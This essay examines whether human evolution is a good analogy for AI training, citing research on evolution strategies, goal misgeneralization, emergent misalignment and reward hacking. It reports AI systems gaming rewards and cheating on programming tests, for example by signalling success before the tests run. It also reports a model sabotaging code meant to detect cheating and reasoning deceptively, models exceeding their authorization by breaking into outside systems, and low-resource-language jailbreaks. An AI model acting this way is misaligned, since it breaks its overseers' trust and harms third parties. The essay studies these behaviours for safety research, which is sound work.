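Human evolution happened once, but researchers can train a network repeatedly and change one condition at a time. They can train the same network by random mutation and by gradient descent to see whether the optimizer matters. They can also train a network towards an aim, change its surroundings, and see whether its behaviour still serves that aim.

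### Mutation against gradients

Evolution strategies (ES) are a training method that works by mutation and scoring. A program makes perhaps 30 copies of a model and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It scores the copies on a task, then moves the original model towards the noise in the copies that beat the average and away from the noise in the others:

Δ*w* = α × (1/*N*) × Σ *z*ᵢεᵢ.

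Here *N* is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy *i*, *z*ᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy scored above the average, and α sets the size of the step. The program never calculates a gradient. Unlike natural selection, it merges all the copies back into a single parent at every step.

Researchers usually compare ES with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes the better answers more likely.

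Many of the comparisons use Countdown, a task in which the model uses arithmetic to make a target number, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained seven models with up to 8 billion weights. ES raised their average accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) retested two models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports that the two methods did about equally well. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) gave both methods the same hardware and time, and ES did better.

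| Study | Model | ES, Countdown | GRPO, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 35% | 23% |

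The Llama rows are the most revealing. Two teams got almost the same score from ES, but one got more than twice as much from GRPO as the other. The choice of GRPO software and settings therefore mattered more than the choice between mutation and gradients. (Abdi and colleagues write that ES came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO for both models, which overlooks this case.)

ES can be efficient when it starts from a pretrained model. It doesn't need memory for gradient calculations, so Sarkar and colleagues could generate 1,024 answers at once on one processor, compared with 64 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues report that ES usually matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many training samples. But when Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a language model from scratch, with about a million mutated copies per step, it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as training a comparison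 network by backpropagation. The ES model reached a slightly lower loss, but the two networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### Drift, forgetting and gaming the reward

Models that score the same on a task can still differ in other ways. Hoy and colleagues measured how far training had moved the weights. After one task, ES had moved them 87 times as far as GRPO. Nearly all of that movement was aimless. If the noise in most directions has no effect on the score, it adds up like a random walk, with a total length of about

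α√(*dT*/*N*),

where *d* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of steps. With their settings (α = 0.00075, 30 copies, 100 steps and about 4 billion weights) the formula gives 87, and they measured 87.3. After four tasks it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights by 1.0 and 1.8.

The mathematics of selection gives reason to expect this difference, since mutation changes even what selection does not act on, while gradient descent mostly leaves it alone. The mutations in the experiments were also far larger than the tiny ones that make the two methods equivalent. Sarkar and colleagues prove that an ES step approaches the gradient in very large networks if the noise in each weight shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, a single mutation was about 95 units long, far longer than the total change GRPO made during training.

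The drift did surprisingly little harm. When Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two trained models in various proportions, the blends worked about as well as the originals. But the ES model lost some general knowledge. After training on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found that a model kept getting worse at an earlier skill after it had stopped improving on Countdown, and ended up about 10% below its best on that skill.

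Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that drift need not cause forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO, yet average scores on untrained tasks held up. They could undo most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, before performance noticeably fell. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting on a small training set, which is plausible, since that study trained on only 200 examples.

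They also found that ES left models with a wider range of solutions. On a set of mathematics tests with equal computation, GRPO did better with one attempt at each problem (52.9% against 49.9%), but ES did slightly better with 32 (78.9% against 78.0%). Models trained with GRPO on easier problems often did worse with many attempts than they had before training. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports the same advantage for ES.

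The result most relevant to aims is about gaming the reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, without checking whether its answers were right. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. ES earned similar rewards without any penalty, and the researchers saw no gaming. They suggest that this is because ES optimizes the average reward across many mutated copies of the model, so a trick helps only if most of the copies can do it.

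That experiment used one model, one simple reward and four runs per setting. The explanation also gives no reason to expect protection against a trick that is easy for all the neighbours. Still, other evidence suggests that the path of training matters as well as the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes reward gaming to updates that drift away from the directions in which a model learns the real task. Its method first trains the model briefly on clean examples, then keeps later updates close to those directions, which substantially delays the gaming.

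So the choice of optimizer changes the side effects, and perhaps how readily a model games its reward. But none of these experiments trained a model on examples that fit two different aims equally well, so they can't show whether mutation and gradients would lead to different aims.

### Networks that learn with their weights frozen

By 2016 researchers had built simple versions of the inner learners that concern Yudkowsky and Soares. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on a long series of small gambling problems, each with two slot machines whose odds were unknown. At every turn the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input. Gradient descent slowly adjusted the weights over many problems. When the researchers then froze the weights and presented new machines, the network tried both and settled on the better one, about as efficiently as algorithms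 mathematicians had designed for the purpose.

In 2018 the group gave a similar network a test that Harry Harlow had used on monkeys in the 1940s. Two unfamiliar pictures appear, one hides a reward, and the same pair comes back for several trials. The trained network guessed on the first trial and was nearly always right from the second. On another test its behaviour looked like planning with a model of the task, although the training method used no such model. A trained network can therefore learn differently from the method that trained it.

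As in the human case, the network had a slow outer process and a fast inner one whose results disappeared at the end of each episode. But Wang and colleagues compared the outer process to dopamine training the front of the brain within one lifetime, rather than to natural selection. The experiment also provides little evidence about lost aims. Selection gave our ancestors hunger and desire as stand-ins for fitness, whereas this network needed no stand-in because the researchers supplied the reward at every step.

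Large language models later developed in-context learning, though their developers had trained them only to predict text. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, by ordinary reinforcement learning. They could read its planned routes from its internal activity and change its moves by altering that activity. In the same year Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an outer process to search for a learning rule instead of a set of weights. The rule it found beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. That experiment fits the mapping Byrnes and Pope prefer, in which the genome corresponds to the training code.

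These results are strong evidence that gradient descent can produce inner learners, as evolution did in humans. But they are weak evidence that such learners appear suddenly, because these appeared in networks that developers had trained on thousands of varied problems, and they improved as training went on.

### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization in 2022. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers trained it for. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the monsters and pits skillfully,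 but it usually ran to the right-hand end and often passed the coin on the way.

Their second example is closer to the human taste for sugar. An agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

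The asymmetry argument predicts this pattern, in which ability carries over to new situations and the aim does not. But the coin agent probably never had the coin as its aim, just as our ancestors never had fitness as theirs. Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the training favoured one over the other. The problem was also easy to reduce, since the agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers moved it in as few as 2% of the training levels. They could do this because they knew which two aims the training had failed to separate, and developers of a large language model often don't know that.

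### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant asked for code inserts security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the questions in a small set chosen to test for misalignment, such as what it wished for the world. It praised Nazis, recommended dangerous medicines to bored people and proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

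One control experiment used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The misalignment nearly vanished. The model had learned to write the same code in both cases, so the broad misalignment must have depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

Other groups soon made the effect stronger and simpler. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even from some small models. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening this pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it improved the model's behavior. They also repaired a misaligned model with about 120 good examples.

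These models learned from bad examples. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same thing could happen when a model learns to cheat during realistic training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to end the program with a signal that means success before the tests had run.

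Once the model learned to cheat, it misbehaved more on all of the researchers' misalignment tests, although they had never rewarded that misbehaviour. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. About half of its answers to simple questions about its goals involved deceptive reasoning. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it stayed misaligned in tasks where it acted by itself.

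Three measures reduced the misalignment: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third, called inoculation prompting, took only a one-line change to the instructions and cut the misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated in nearly every case.

The rates don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong, since the researchers taught the model the tricks in advance and picked vulnerable tasks. But the experiment shows that a flawed reward can also worsen behaviour it doesn't directly reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that such effects can survive later safety training.

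Inoculation has no counterpart in natural selection. A gene for hoarding food spreads or disappears according to its effects, and explaining the behavior to the hoarder doesn't change what the gene does. A language model has already learned from human text what kind of person usually cheats, so training it on the same act can teach it different things in different contexts. This gives developers a tool that selection lacked, but also the added problem of foreseeing what else their rewards will teach the model.

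### Does alignment generalize further than ability?

Beren Millidge disputed the asymmetry argument in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. He argues that outcomes are usually easier to judge than to bring about, and that language models pick up human values early because so much human writing is about those values.

Some results support him. In 2022, OpenAI trained early models to follow instructions, almost entirely with English examples, and the models also became better at following instructions in other languages. Emergent misalignment supports part of his case too. If a few thousand examples of bad code can shift a model's behaviour on questions about medicine and politics, the model must already connect good and bad conduct across those fields. The connection works in both directions, which is presumably why about 120 good examples could reverse the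 shift.

Other results favour Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4. By trying several such languages, they got harmful answers to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. The model's ability to understand and answer had carried over to those languages better than its training to refuse. Developers have improved their safety training since then, but Anthropic's cheating model showed a similar gap between its behaviour in conversations and in independent work.

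The two sets of results are consistent if we distinguish knowing what people want from acting on it. Models do seem to apply their knowledge of human values very widely, as Millidge expects, and this is the strongest part of Millidge's argument. But safety depends on their tendency to act on that knowledge. This tendency depends much more on the details of training, and a small amount of further training can reverse it.

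Soares's prediction still fits these experiments better than a simple reading of human evolution would. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection could not make them desire it, whereas the repairs to misaligned models worked quickly because the models already represented good conduct. None of the experiments tested what happens when a system becomes far more capable than its trainers, which is the case he cares about.

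### Does evolution predict anything else?

In an online discussion of a 2023 post by Soares, a critic asked whether the analogy with human evolution predicts anything about neural networks apart from doom. The critic argued that natural selection doesn't help an engineer choose between the Adam optimizer and its variants, and that it plays no part in the main theories of how networks learn. If the analogy explains nothing else about networks, people have little reason to trust what it implies about their aims.

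A defender answered by listing parallels between evolution and network training. Species adapt too closely to one niche, as networks overfit their training data. Both lose abilities they no longer use. Both learn best at a moderate rate of change, and both can go through long periods of little change followed by rapid improvement. The critic replied that people had noticed these parallels after the fact, and that some are loose. For instance, engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and the critic knew of nothing similar in evolution. The defender pointed out that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, which might be the same effect.

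The critic preferred the brain as a model. It inspired convolutional networks, which process images somewhat like the visual cortex, and the practice of replaying old experiences during training. The critic couldn't name a comparable advance that came from thinking about natural selection. Another participant thought the critic expected too much of the evolution analogy, which was originally meant only to show that selecting hard for something doesn't necessarily produce a mind that wants it.

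The ES experiments test the analogy more fairly than a list of parallels does, and their results partly support the critic. Evolutionary theory correctly predicts that mutation will move weights that don't affect the score. But gradient training moved the weights far less, so an engineer who had used evolution to predict GRPO's side effects would have been wrong. Experiments on a particular training method are much better evidence of what that method will do than evolution is.

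Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the broader complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain any observation with the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer, but their argument still deserves a reply. They say Yudkowsky and Soares can attribute a model's bad behavior to alien drives and its good behavior to training that taught it to seem friendly. By the same logic, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

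The cookie comparison leaves out the training. Nobody has rewarded the colleague thousands of times for looking generous, so the cookies are better evidence of kindness than a trained model's politeness. Anthropic's cheating model was polite in conversation and still sabotaged code. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory has to rule something out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to behave well until it can get away with behaving badly, so years of good behaviour hardly count against that part of their view, which makes it very difficult to test. The claim that ability carries over better than aims can be tested in existing systems, and so far it has held in some experiments and failed in others.

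Barnett and colleagues also argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares offer as a sign of alien drives fits a theory of human drives better. The cases include blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitism, which are all things people do. Work on emergent misalignment supports this argument, since OpenAI's researchers traced the effect to something like a human villain from the training text. That is a reason to doubt that current models have unrecognizable motives, but a capable system with a villain's motives would also be dangerous.

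They add that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems they noticed. This is true, but the method depends on problems staying small enough to fix.

### When models exceed their authorized scope

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had exceeded their authorization, in some cases by breaking into outside organizations' computer systems during security tests. These reports are observations rather than experiments, since the companies weren't comparing two kinds of training. The models had also often been assigned to break into computers.

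Such a case has at least three possible explanations. The model may have a wrong aim, such as getting a high score by any means. It may have learned from a badly set reward, if earlier training rewarded success and never penalized crossing a boundary. Or it may have misjudged the situation and taken a real system for part of the exercise. These explanations can overlap, since a badly set reward can produce a wrong aim. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish them, but it may be incomplete or misleading.

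Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misread the boundary, but a model that learned to ignore boundaries needs different training. To find out which they have, developers can repeat the task and change one thing at a time, such as stating the boundary more clearly or removing any points gained by crossing it. If the model describes the boundary correctly and crosses it even though it gains no points, poor judgement is an unlikely explanation. Developers would still have to work out whether the model has a goal they didn't intend or is repeating a habit it learned from an earlier reward.
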